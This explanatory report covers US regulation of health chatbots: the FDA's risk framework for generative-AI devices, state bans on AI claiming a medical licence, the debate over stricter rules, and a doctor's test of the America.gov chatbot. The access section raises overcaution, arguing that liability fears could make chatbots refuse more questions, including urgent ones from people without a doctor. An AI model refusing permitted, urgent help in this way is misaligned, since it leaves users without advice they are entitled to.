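In a discussion paper on 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for comment on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, and how to evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. In the paper, the FDA considers how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A program that explains a diagnosis would rank low on both. Utah's acne system acts more independently, but its short list of treatments limits the consequences. A program that changed a patient's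 epilepsy medicine by itself would rank high on both.

*GenAI*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. States, not the FDA, traditionally license doctors. The discussion paper concerns medical devices, so any rules that follow from it may not apply to general chatbots.

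### Chatbots that pose as clinicians

Several states have restricted AI products that imply they have a medical licence. California's Assembly Bill 489, in effect since January 2026, bans terms in an AI system's advertising or operation that imply its care or advice comes from a licensed person. The state's licensing boards can enforce it against companies that develop or deploy such systems. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care. A 2025 Illinois law goes further and prohibits companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it.

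The California rule could apply to a custom chatbot that calls itself a cardiologist, but it wouldn't apply to one that gives the wrong dose of a heart medicine without making such a claim. Removing a false title may reduce misplaced trust, but the warning experiments suggest that people can still rely on advice they know comes from AI. The lawsuits against OpenAI raise the separate question of whether a chatbot can practise medicine without claiming to be a doctor.

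### Stricter rules or easier access?

One argument for stricter rules is that a general chatbot can recommend a dose without its developer having to give regulators evidence or hold a licence. A company must provide evidence before it sells a new medicine, and a doctor needs a licence to prescribe it. Patients can't make up for the missing checks by choosing a chatbot carefully, because they often can't recognise a wrong detail and a chatbot's popularity is a poor guide to its accuracy. Modi and colleagues also argue for long-term monitoring, since safeguards can change with each update. Nobody currently knows how often chatbots harm people, and a duty to report serious incidents would help to establish this.

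One argument for keeping AI advice accessible is that many people would otherwise get none. Users with low incomes were especially likely to tell KFF that they turned to AI because of the cost of seeing a provider. In the NOHARM test, even the weakest AI system was safer than doing nothing. If rules made developers fear liability for every answer, they could make their systems refuse more questions, including urgent ones from people with no doctor. A long approval process could also leave patients with an older, less accurate model while its replacement waited for review.

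The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in lighter rules. But it accepts that the FDA should consider how independently a device operates and the consequences of its errors.

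Much of the disagreement is about whether patients would otherwise see a doctor. Regulators can't easily identify which patients would, but they can set different rules for different kinds of advice. They could set stricter requirements for advice on individual doses and stopping medicines, while still letting chatbots explain a disease, prepare someone for an appointment or list questions for a pharmacist. This would still disadvantage patients without a doctor, who sometimes need to know what dose to take.

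### The America.gov test

On 29 September 2026, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The same day, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering only from official government sources. It was built with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

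For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, published by CBS News, Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong. The test is a useful check on Kennedy's claim, but it is a poor basis for an error rate because one doctor ran it at the time of the launch. It also can't show how well the chatbot handles doses, diets for a particular illness or the price a patient will pay.

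Using only official sources should keep out invented diseases and most marketing, but it also makes the chatbot depend on the agencies that publish those sources. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. If one of them published a mistaken claim about a vaccine, the chatbot could repeat it with an official citation.

The answers can also change without notice. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that America.gov at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including about the 2020 election, but soon stopped answering certain political questions. The report is about politics, but health answers Gounder checked in September could also have changed since.
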